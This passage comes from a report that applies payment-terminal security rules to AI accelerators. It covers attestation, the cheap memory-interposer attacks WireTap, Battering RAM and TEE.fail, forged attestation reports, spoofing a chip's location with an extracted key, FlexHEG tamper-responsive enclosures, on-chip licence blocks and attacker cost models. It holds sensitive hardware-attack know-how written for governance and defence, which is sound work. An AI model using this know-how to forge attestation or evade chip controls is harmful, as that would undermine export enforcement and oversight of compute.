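MPoC allows the phone to do both jobs, so the separation between the PIN and the account number depends much more on software. The payment application looks for signs that somebody has altered the operating system, attached a debugging tool or changed the application itself. It reports the results to a monitoring service, a process called attestation. The service compares them with the results a healthy phone would give, and it can stop the phone being checked from taking payments. Laboratories evaluate the software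 and the monitoring, and the provider has to keep both up to date as new attacks appear.

The obvious weakness is that the phone reports on itself, so an attacker with full control of it could try to send the answers an uncompromised phone would send. Many phones make this harder by keeping a signing key in a protected part of the processor, so the system still relies on some security hardware, though the payment industry didn't design it. Monitoring also can't detect a camera pointed at the screen.

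It is hard to tell how well phones have performed. The estimate of 84.9 million small mobile readers in use in 2025 doesn't measure adoption, because many of those readers have their own keypads and MPoC doesn't require a reader. There also seems to be no public count of PINs stolen through SPoC or MPoC systems. The British and European statistics group fraud by how criminals used the card, so they wouldn't separate PINs stolen from phones from those stolen elsewhere.

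The Council's decision to allow phones is therefore better evidence of what risk the industry accepts than of how safe the phones are. Its reasoning seems sound for payments made in person. The customer's card still keeps its keys in a tamper-resistant chip, and the bank can refuse a suspicious payment and replace a stolen PIN within days. Someone still has to cover any money stolen in the meantime. UK Finance says British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, but in the European data for 2024, payment users bore 38% of the losses.

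Remote monitoring is most useful when thieves have to return to the network to profit from what they stole. They have to do this with a PIN, which is useless until somebody tries to withdraw money or make a payment, but they can run a copied AI model on their own computers without anyone's permission.

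## Physical security of AI accelerators: tests and proposals

Data-centre accelerators already have some of the protections of a payment terminal. They check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware, hold secret keys and can prove their identity to a remote computer. But manufacturers designed these features mainly to stop attackers who control a server's software. The features offer much less protection against someone who opens the server, and in 2025 researchers showed that the equipment for such an attack can be cheap.

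### What current accelerators protect

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two common protections for firmware. Secure boot allows a device to run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection also makes the device reject old versions, to prevent the kind of downgrade that STM Cyber found on a PAX terminal. On some chips, an attacker with physical access can defeat secure boot by disturbing the voltage during the signature check.

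A second group of features, called confidential computing, protects the data of a customer who rents a server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works when an Intel processor controls Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. The processor encrypts the customer's part of main memory with keys that the server's operating system never has. The hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators. Before sending any data, the customer can check signed reports from the processor and the accelerator about their identity and software. The accelerator releases its session keys only if these reports are valid.

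An accelerator's own fast memory sits in the same package as its processor, so it is hard to put a probe between them. The server's main memory is much easier to reach because it comes in modules that plug into slots on the motherboard.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel all exclude physical attacks from the threat models of their confidential computing products, according to Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article. None of them makes the exclusion prominent, and many of their customers wrongly claim broader protection. The payment standards, by contrast, assume that an attacker will have physical possession of the terminal.

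### Cheap attacks on a server's memory

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 each use an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | Servers affected | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, and AMD | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, and AMD | About $1,000 |

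The Intel models come from Intel's own notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). SecurityWeek gives the cost of Battering RAM, and Unmitigated Risk, a commentator's website, gives the cost of TEE.fail. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says TEE.fail cost the same as WireTap, the work it extended.

TEE.fail is the most important of the three for AI because it works on newer servers. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the server's owner already has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while the forum post says about 15. The figures may cover different steps, but either is short enough to fit within a maintenance visit.

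The researchers forged a signed report for an Intel server. The report described the server's software with meaningless values, yet it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. As with ROCA, an owner could therefore misreport what a server was running, but this attack did not require a weak key.

According to Schneier on Security, TEE.fail also defeats Nvidia's protection. The interposer is in the server's main memory, so this doesn't show that anyone has read the secrets inside an Nvidia accelerator. The weakness is probably in the encrypted link between the accelerator and the server's processor. Nvidia's system depends on that processor being trustworthy, and a forged report can make an untrustworthy one look genuine.

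Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were out of scope. According to the forum post, AMD planned no firmware updates. Intel told customers to protect their servers physically and pointed to an extra memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors that could help against Battering RAM. The Battering RAM researchers said no software or firmware update could fix the problem, and they published everything needed to build the attack device.

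*TEE Anchor* (September 2026) explains why Battering RAM and TEE.fail are hard to fix. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can learn from repetition. To change this, manufacturers would have to redesign the encryption circuit inside the processor. An earlier Intel design varied the encryption with every write, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. The paper calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

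It proposes instead that an organisation vouch for the machine, so that customers don't rely on the chip's signature alone. This makes sense for a reputable cloud company with guards and cameras, where the manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is also defensible. Neither the vouching nor the exclusion is adequate if the building's owner is the attacker.

Like the British terminals of 2008, these servers protect secrets inside a chip but leave an accessible data line next to it. The attacks on the servers worked even though their line, unlike the terminals', is encrypted.

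### Proposals for sealed accelerators

Interest in using chips to enforce rules grew after two reports in January 2024. Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* for the research organisation RAND, and Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Petrie and Aarne cite both for the idea of an accelerator that stops working unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its licence. They also credit the RAND report with a way to limit how many accelerators can train a model together, and use the CNAS report's concept of a covert adversary, who cheats only when expecting not to be caught.

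An owner who can replace a chip's firmware or reset its clock can run it without a valid licence. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal, commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, therefore adds physical protection. Its first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes a sealed enclosure containing the accelerator, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work and signs statements about it, such as how much computing went into training a model. It can also block work that breaks an agreed rule.

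If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the system would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the statements. It could also permanently disable the accelerator. Erasing the keys is normally enough for a payment terminal, but an accelerator can still do valuable calculations without them.

Petrie and Aarne's report, the second part of the series, suggests three ways to destroy the chip:

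- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it. This needs no change to the accelerator's main chip, so it would suit existing designs.
- The chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage makes permanent. The wrong pattern of connections would stop it from working, but the manufacturer would have to design them in from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn its critical parts. They call this option more experimental.

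The right response depends on who the attacker is. Petrie and Aarne consider four situations:

| Purpose | Assumed attacker | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that cheats secretly, with a few trusted employees | Evidence of tampering that random inspections would find |
| Checking compliance with a treaty | A state that cheats secretly, perhaps with hundreds of specialists | Evidence of tampering, inspections and intelligence work |
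| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly, perhaps with thousands of specialists | Permanent disablement before the attacker can get around the rules |
| Protecting an AI model | An outside thief or a dishonest employee | Immediate erasure of data and keys |

A model thief may need to open only one device, but a state that wants to escape a licensing rule may have to modify thousands or millions. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say it is hard to estimate what each further device would cost it. The payment industry's exploitation score was designed to estimate the effort of repeating an attack, yet their bibliography contains no PCI or EMV document. The closest source is a general textbook on security engineering by Ross Anderson, one of the Cambridge researchers who attacked the British terminals.

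The April 2025 FlexHEG report set a goal of having FlexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. It also estimated that a version built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace older hardware in frontier AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started when the report came out, this would have happened in about 2029 at the earliest.

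This is why their first project is a tamper-evident enclosure that technicians could add to existing accelerators. They think engineers could adapt known methods, such as seals, locks and cameras, in 2 to 10 person-years and have something usable within one to three years. Some of these methods come from nuclear inspections. The whole programme, including the guarantee processor and its software, would cost $10 million to $100 million. These are planning estimates, and they recommend testing the enclosure against experts who try to defeat it and in conditions close to those of a real data centre.

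The guarantee processor can start out much simpler. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a February 2026 paper, draws on the FlexHEG reports but studies readings from the accelerator itself. Measurements like these could show what a chip is doing but wouldn't stop its owner from tampering with the measuring instrument.

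### Getting power, heat and data through the enclosure

Manufacturers can use resin to seal the circuits that hold a payment terminal's secrets because the terminal's processor uses little power. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must continuously cross the protective boundary. Nvidia's NVL72 system holds 72 Blackwell accelerators, which at that rate would produce about 86 kilowatts.

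Petrie and Aarne describe two places for the boundary. It could run between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would then have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. It could instead surround both, in which case air or liquid would have to carry the heat out.

Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker could use to insert a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. The sensor would have to avoid false alarms from dust and fan vibration. The tests of radio sensing they cite used only metal probes, so it is unclear whether the method would detect plastic or glass ones.

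Liquid cooling looks more promising. The coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. No pipe would then run from outside the enclosure to the chip, although the heat exchanger would take up space and make cooling less efficient. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) notes that racks of Blackwell accelerators and their successors already use liquid cooling, so data centres wouldn't have to install it just for security.

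The enclosure also needs a substantial electrical connection, because a 1,200-watt chip draws about 25 amps at 48 volts, a common supply voltage in servers. The chip runs at a much lower voltage, so its power must be converted. If the conversion circuits are outside the enclosure, an attacker can disturb the chip's supply directly. Putting them inside makes this harder but adds to the heat.

Data links are easier to protect because encryption can replace a physical barrier. An H100, Nvidia's main accelerator before Blackwell, exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators and 128 with the rest of the server. If the enclosure contains the accelerator's memory, the fastest traffic never leaves the enclosure. The other links need encryption, which Blackwell already provides. But an interposer can still reach the server's main memory if it stays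 outside, so either the enclosure should include that memory or the system should not trust anything stored there.

The size of the enclosure involves another trade-off. An enclosure around one chip has a small surface to defend, and an attacker who opens it gets only one accelerator. One around a whole rack is quicker to design and can use standard parts, but a single successful attack gives access to every accelerator in the rack.

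### What bank security modules can offer

Banks' hardware security modules are the nearest commercial equivalent to a FlexHEG enclosure. Many are certified under the US government standard FIPS 140. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with its highest rating, level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model.

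That record is encouraging but hard to interpret. The manufacturers publish little about their tamper protection, and researchers have had far fewer of these expensive devices to test than payment terminals. The older IBM model was the 4758, which had the elaborate mesh that Drimer and colleagues had described. The researchers got its key by exploiting its software, so they didn't have to get past the mesh.

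A security module is also easier to protect than an AI accelerator. It handles keys and short messages, so it doesn't need an accelerator's cooling or fast links. The bank that owns it wants the protection to work, while the owner of a FlexHEG device might not.

### False alarms and repairs

There seem to be no published false-alarm rates for a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne make keeping false alarms rare a design goal but do not specify a rate. Rates from payment terminals would be a poor substitute even if manufacturers published them, because people drop terminals, whereas accelerators stay in racks and are exposed to strong vibration, coolant leaks and rapid temperature changes when a large job starts or stops.

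The false-alarm rate would have to be low. In a data centre with 16,000 accelerators, a rate of 1% a year would mean 160 false alarms a year, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 16. If each alarm destroyed a chip, the 1% rate would destroy about 4% of the chips in four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally regard a cost increase of 1% to 2% as a significant burden, though regulation might make 5% acceptable.

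A false alarm would do much less damage if it only erased the keys and an inspector could restore them, as with a terminal. But that response doesn't stop a state that has decided to break a treaty openly, since it can keep the inspector out. Defending against the most determined owners therefore means that false alarms do more damage to honest ones.

Repairs are a problem even without false alarms. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Many of these wouldn't have required opening an accelerator, but some technicians would need regular access to the equipment.

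Opening an enclosure for repairs gives the owner an excuse to tamper with it, but an enclosure that holds many parts is difficult to keep closed. If each accelerator had a 1% chance of needing a repair in a given year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 52% chance of needing at least one repair that year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. Working around a failed accelerator is easier in an NVL72, where central switches connect all the accelerators, than in Google's systems, where each chip also passes on its neighbours' data.

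Batteries can fail, and an accelerator might spend months in a warehouse before anyone switches it on. A physically unclonable function needs no battery because it generates a key from tiny variations in a material, such as the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer recreate the key. However, generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key also doesn't disable the accelerator unless the chip needs it to run. If the key only protects firmware that is the same on every chip, one leaked copy of that firmware could unlock them all.

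### Location checks

Governments have so far pursued the more modest goal of finding out where exported accelerators are. US export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers evade them by shipping through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shell companies often import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

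One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known location. The chip signs its reply with its own key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Congestion can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

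The method works only if the key stays in the chip. An owner who extracted it could send the accelerator to China and have an ordinary computer in Malaysia answer the messages. The 2025 attacks on server memory do not show that an accelerator's own key can be extracted, but nobody has publicly shown that it would withstand a well-equipped owner, since Nvidia excludes physical attacks.

Nvidia's version of location verification is part of Fleet Intelligence, a program customers install to monitor the condition of their accelerators. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, it estimates location using the accelerators' confidential computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell, which has more attestation features than earlier generations. An Nvidia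 official said the estimate would be about as accurate as those of other internet services, which is enough to suggest a country but not a building.

The program was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it, and would inspect their sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the program already covered more than 100,000 accelerators. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty. A smuggler can leave the program off, so it will help catch him only if somebody investigates the missing reports.

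Inspections also depend on cooperation. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed says it obeys the export rules. The US Justice Department is investigating.

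### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Members of both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The week before the vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

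A proposed US act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century.

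The proposed Chip Security Act may not require anything new inside the chip. The July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted periodic inspections, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, or delay measurements. An August amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) called for technology already feasible at enactment. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a machine-generated summary of the original bill, also mentions a duty to report tampering or diversion. Reporting would help inspectors, but it is a much weaker requirement than a tamper response because someone has to notice the tampering and be willing to admit it.

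Supporters argue that tracking would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says that without tracking, the Commerce Department must either restrict exports broadly, which drives customers to Chinese chips, or approve them and accept a lot of smuggling. The department has few staff to follow shipments through several countries. Automated checks could show them where to look, even if a skilled owner could defeat some checks.

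The industry has been more doubtful. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia had earlier resisted proposals for tracking hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which gives the company a commercial reason to worry about trust. Nvidia denies that its chips have any backdoors. It has also described the known diversion as tiny compared with the computing power China already has.

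The claim that tracking is unworkable has become harder to defend. Researchers have demonstrated delay measurements on H100s, and Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own program. In Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet its requirements. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Infobae also cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that signals from the chip would be the cheapest of the permitted methods.

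Sceptics have a stronger argument about the limits of location checks, since a chip may be in its permitted location while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. The act also wouldn't let anyone switch off a smuggled accelerator. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. That would bring the 2024 licensing idea into legislation and give owners a much stronger reason to attack the chip itself.

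## Payment requirements applied to an accelerator

A payment terminal protects secrets from thieves. An AI accelerator may also have to enforce a limit on its owner, such as a cap on how many chips can train one model. The difference matters most after the tamper sensors trip and the device erases its keys. A terminal can then no longer take payments, but an accelerator can still train a model, because the arithmetic doesn't require the keys.

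| Purpose of the protection | Effect of erasing the keys |
|---|---|
| Keep a model secret | Ends the threat, if the chip finishes before the thief copies the model |
| Prove how the owner used the chip | Stops the chip from signing reports, which can prompt an inspection |
| Enforce a limit on the owner | None, unless the chip needs the keys to compute |

For the second purpose, somebody has to notice when reports are missing. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and investigating any accelerator that fails to send one.

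For the third purpose, they suggest encrypting data that the accelerator can't run without, such as the coefficients that tune it. If these differed from chip to chip, an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure would still have to repeat it on every chip.

### A chip that stays off by default

A licence can restrict what a chip's owner can do without relying on key erasure. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed firmware that disables a chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. He thought existing chips might support this within a year if they had firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. But an owner could defeat it by physically attacking the hardware.

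His later design puts the check into the chip's circuits. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes thousands of small "security blocks" spread across an accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
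3. The authority signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

A payment terminal works until a sensor detects an attack, so an attacker who disables the sensor defeats the protection. This chip stays off until it receives permission, and it doesn't need to store a secret because anyone may know the public key.

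The design makes each chip laborious to unlock. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, and that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. If the attacker had to alter 5,000 blocks, each alteration succeeded 99.9% of the time, and one failure ruined the chip, fewer than 1% of attempts to unlock a chip would succeed.

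That calculation assumes he has to attack each block separately. A logical error common to all the blocks, or a stolen licence-signing key, could unlock every chip at almost no further cost, much as the flaw in Infineon's shared library exposed many products. Petrie therefore recommends several block designs and different signing keys for different batches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies this kind of on-chip control as still needing research and cites an assessment that no working prototypes exist.

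The payment industry has a modest precedent for such licences in version 6.1 of the terminal rules, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PIN Transaction Security (PTS) Point of Interaction (POI) Modular Security Requirements* (2022). A PIN-capable card reader that works with an ordinary phone must obtain "secure enablement tokens" from the monitoring system before it can operate. The rule sets no minimum score for running the reader without a token, probably because a reader that the payment network rejects is of little use to its owner.

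### How many devices make an attack worthwhile

Suppose an attacker spends *F* to work out an attack and *E* to repeat it on each device. Each successful attack is worth *V* to him, and he attacks *n* devices. He profits if his total gain exceeds his total cost:

*nV* > *F* + *nE*

Subtracting *nE* from both sides gives *n*(*V* − *E*) > *F*. If *V* is greater than *E*, dividing by the difference gives the break-even point:

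*n* > *F*/(*V* − *E*)

If *V* is no greater than *E*, the attack never pays, however many devices he has.

This is ordinary cost accounting, not a formula from the payment standards, and the dollar figures that follow are illustrative. If *F* is $1,000,000 and *E* is $1,000, the attacker needs more than 250 devices to profit when each is worth $5,000 to him, or at least 53 when each is worth $20,000.

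*V* is the gain from defeating the protection, which may differ from the chip's price. An owner who could buy an equivalent unrestricted chip wouldn't pay more than its price to unlock this one. If nobody will sell him an unrestricted chip, unlocking could be worth much more than the normal price.

Because *V* is so uncertain, it is more useful to calculate how small it can be before an attack becomes unprofitable. An attack on a fleet of *n* devices is profitable if *V* is greater than *E* + *F*/*n*. The table keeps the same *F* and *E* and uses fleet sizes from Petrie and Aarne.

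| Fleet | Accelerators | Research cost per device | Gain per device above which an attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia NVL72 rack | 72 | $13,889 | $14,889 |
| DeepSeek's training run for its V3 model | 2,048 | $488 | $1,488 |
| Meta's training run for Llama 3 | 16,000 | $63 | $1,063 |

In a large fleet, the research cost per chip is small. Suppose unlocking each of the 16,000 chips is worth $20,000. To make the attack unprofitable, a designer would have to raise *F* alone about 300-fold, from $1 million to $304 million, or *E* alone about 20-fold, from $1,000 to about $19,940.

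The terminal rules require 35 points for a PIN key, but 20 of those can come from research, which the owner of 16,000 chips has to do only once. For large fleets, the minimum score for exploitation therefore matters more than the total.

### Why the exploitation score is only a rough guide to *E*

The exploitation score still isn't a good measure of the cost per device, because the PCI Security Standards Council scores "initial exploitation", the first time somebody repeats the attack. A team that had already unlocked a thousand chips would work faster and ruin fewer chips.

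The scoring of equipment causes a larger error. The EU's method adds 6 points for exploitation when an attack needs a bespoke machine, but the attacker can reuse the machine. A $5 million machine used on 16,000 chips costs about $310 per chip. For a large fleet, reusable equipment belongs in *F*, even though the score counts it in both phases.

The EU's time bands are also too wide. At an assumed labour cost of $100 an hour, an attack that takes a full working day costs $800 per device and one that takes a full month costs $18,000. The two attacks differ by only two exploitation points, but the difference in cost could decide whether attacking a whole fleet is profitable. A standard for accelerators should therefore require a direct estimate of the hours and money needed to attack the hundredth or thousandth device, excluding tools the attacker can reuse.

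Failed attempts raise the cost further, especially if the tamper response destroys the chip. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed and *L* the value of the lawful use that the owner loses when an attempt destroys a chip. The break-even point becomes

*n* > *F*/(*sV* − (1 − *s*)*L* − *E*)

If *V* and *L* are both $20,000, and *F* and *E* stay the same, an attacker who succeeds 90% of the time needs 67 devices to break even. An attacker who succeeds half the time loses money no matter how many devices he has, because he needs a success rate above 52.5% to profit. Destruction therefore strongly deters an owner who can still use his chips lawfully, but it deters him much less once he has lost his licence, because a locked chip is of little use to him.

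### How the two settings differ

| | Payment terminal or card | Accelerator that restricts its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the device | A merchant or cardholder, usually honest | The owner, who may be the attacker |
| Time and privacy for an attack | Often minutes in a shop; unlimited with a stolen device | Unlimited, in the owner's own building |
| Spare samples | A few that the attacker buys or steals | Possibly thousands from the same fleet |
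| State resources | Not a normal assumption | Possibly thousands of specialists |
| Value per device | Data from one shop's customers, or one card account | Years of computing, or a copy of a valuable model |
| What one extracted key unlocks | Usually one terminal's later messages, or one card | One chip's identity, and sometimes a model or other chips' data |
| Remote monitoring | The bank sees payments that go online | Possible, but the chip can compute offline |
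| Replacement after a false alarm | A cheap terminal within days | An expensive chip, perhaps during a training run |
| Service life and approval life | Approval for five or six years; sometimes use for ten or more | About three or four years of frontier use; no established approval period |
| Who bears the loss | Banks, shops and some customers | The model's developer, or people outside the data centre |

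Most of the accelerator column is inferred from how data centres work. The figure for specialists comes from Petrie and Aarne's threat model, and the estimate of service life is also theirs. They cite calculations by the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. The old chips may remain useful for other work much longer.

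One extracted key can expose more than one accelerator. In the encryption scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who compromised one recipient could read everything its senders transmitted with those keys, or impersonate the senders. A separate key for every pair of devices would limit the damage but would be harder to manage in a large cluster.

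The incentives in the last row of the table may be the hardest to change. Banks lose money when terminals fail, and the card networks can use liability rules to make shops buy better ones. The owner of an accelerator might gain from defeating its protection while other people were harmed. A regulator would have to create the incentive to keep the protection intact, for example with large fines or the loss of future chip supplies.

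### Rules that carry over

The sorting of payment rules in this part and the next two is inferred from the rules' text. It assumes an accelerator with a separate security processor, as in the FlexHEG proposal.

The rules on software and keys need little change. A terminal must check new firmware and refuse remote administration by anyone who can't prove their identity. It must not move an unencrypted key from a more secure component to a less secure one. Its maker must sign software under dual control, so that one person can't do it alone. An accelerator needs the same protection for its firmware and stronger protection for its licences. Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use a licence-signing key.

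The ban on hidden functions also carries over to accelerators. The terminal rules require the manufacturer to review its firmware for undocumented features, and the device may perform only the functions in its published security policy. Buyers of accelerators also worry about backdoors, but a foreign government is unlikely to accept the manufacturer's own review. FlexHEG's designers would publish the design so that every party could examine it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that they would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

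Controls on manufacture and shipping are useful for both payment terminals and AI accelerators. A terminal in transit carries a secret that it must erase if anyone alters the terminal, and the site that loads the payment keys can check that the secret is still there. If a terminal has no tamper detection, the manufacturer must be able to account for its location at all times. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adapts US government security controls to AI, likewise calls for chip makers to use anti-tamper measures in design, manufacturing and integration. It warns that someone who modifies a chip in the factory could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

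Neither document is enough if the manufacturer's own government is a possible attacker. For that case, Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing their circuits with the approved design.

The repair rules for terminals also carry over to accelerators. Authorised repair centres must control who resets a terminal's tamper mechanism, then inspect and test the device. Manufacturers must also give instructions for recording each terminal's repairs, whereabouts, loss or theft. An accelerator scheme would need somebody other than the owner to keep these records, to prevent an owner from tampering with a chip and reporting it as lost.

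Several of EMVCo's practices also suit accelerators, including its site audits, its reviews of old certificates against new attacks, and composite evaluation.

### Rules that need a higher threshold

| Subject | Payment practice | Change for an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting keys | 35 points, including 15 for exploitation | A much higher minimum for each further device |
| Altering sensitive functions | 26 points, including 13 for exploitation | At least as much as for extracting keys |
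| Leakage of keys through power use or emissions | No "feasible" recovery, but no minimum score | A measured minimum that assumes months of access |
| Spare samples | More points for an attack that needs more of them | Few or no points if the owner already has them |
| Firmware | Approval for up to three years | More frequent updates, which the chip enforces |
| Laboratory testing | Probably no more than about three months of attacks on a smartcard product | Longer testing, with a second laboratory |

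The second row reverses the priorities used for terminals, where PIN keys get the most protection. The owner of a restricted accelerator may not care about its keys but wants to change the function that enforces the limit, so that function needs the strongest protection.

In the firmware row, the mechanism changes and the period is shorter. A terminal continues to work after its firmware approval expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor that could block an accelerator if it missed a required update, for example one due every three months. This would spread security fixes quickly, but whoever controlled the updates could also shut down a country's data centres by withholding them. The paper's proposal would allow several states to share that control.

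Existing security components may also need new tests before a regulator can rely on them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that using them to govern AI would make them much more attractive targets and could make a successful attack much more harmful. A component may have gone unbroken so far only because breaking it was not worth the effort.

Meeting higher thresholds costs more, but manufacturers can spend more on protecting an accelerator than a terminal. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 5% would be acceptable under regulation, and 20% with support from senior leaders. Assuming a chip price of $30,000, this would allow $1,500 or $6,000 for protection. However, the protection must also work with modern accelerators and be usable at scale, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described achieving both affordably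 as an outstanding challenge.

### Rules that fail

The central rule on tamper response fails when the aim is to restrict the owner. It doesn't set a minimum score for making a terminal work again, because a repaired terminal still can't take payments without new keys. An owner attacking an accelerator, however, might only need to restore the chip to service. A new rule would have to set a minimum score for restoring a chip after its tamper response, or require the response to disable the chip permanently.

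Malone describes an exception in version 7.0 for keys that a terminal doesn't erase. The exception works for some accelerator keys but not others. One of its two conditions is forward secrecy, which a key that decrypts a stored AI model can't provide, because anyone who gets the key can read the stored file.

The other condition, that extracting the key destroys the processor, could work well for a location check if the key were in the accelerator's main chip. An owner who extracted the key to fake the chip's location would then destroy the accelerator he wanted to smuggle. If the key were in a separate security chip, he could destroy that chip and still have a working accelerator.

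The rule that a terminal must reinitialise its memory at least every 24 hours also doesn't suit a whole accelerator. Training a large model can take weeks, and clearing the accelerators' memory every day would interrupt training, although developers could save the model and resume. The rule could still apply to the small security processor. Other rules have no use on an accelerator, such as those on shielding the keypad from onlookers and keeping the card slot in the customer's view.

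The payment industry's approval and inspection requirements would not work for accelerators on their own. A shop needs a card network's approval to take cards, but an accelerator's owner doesn't need that approval. He also can't be the only inspector if he is the suspected attacker. Payment certification would therefore need a licence, a law or a treaty to make it binding.

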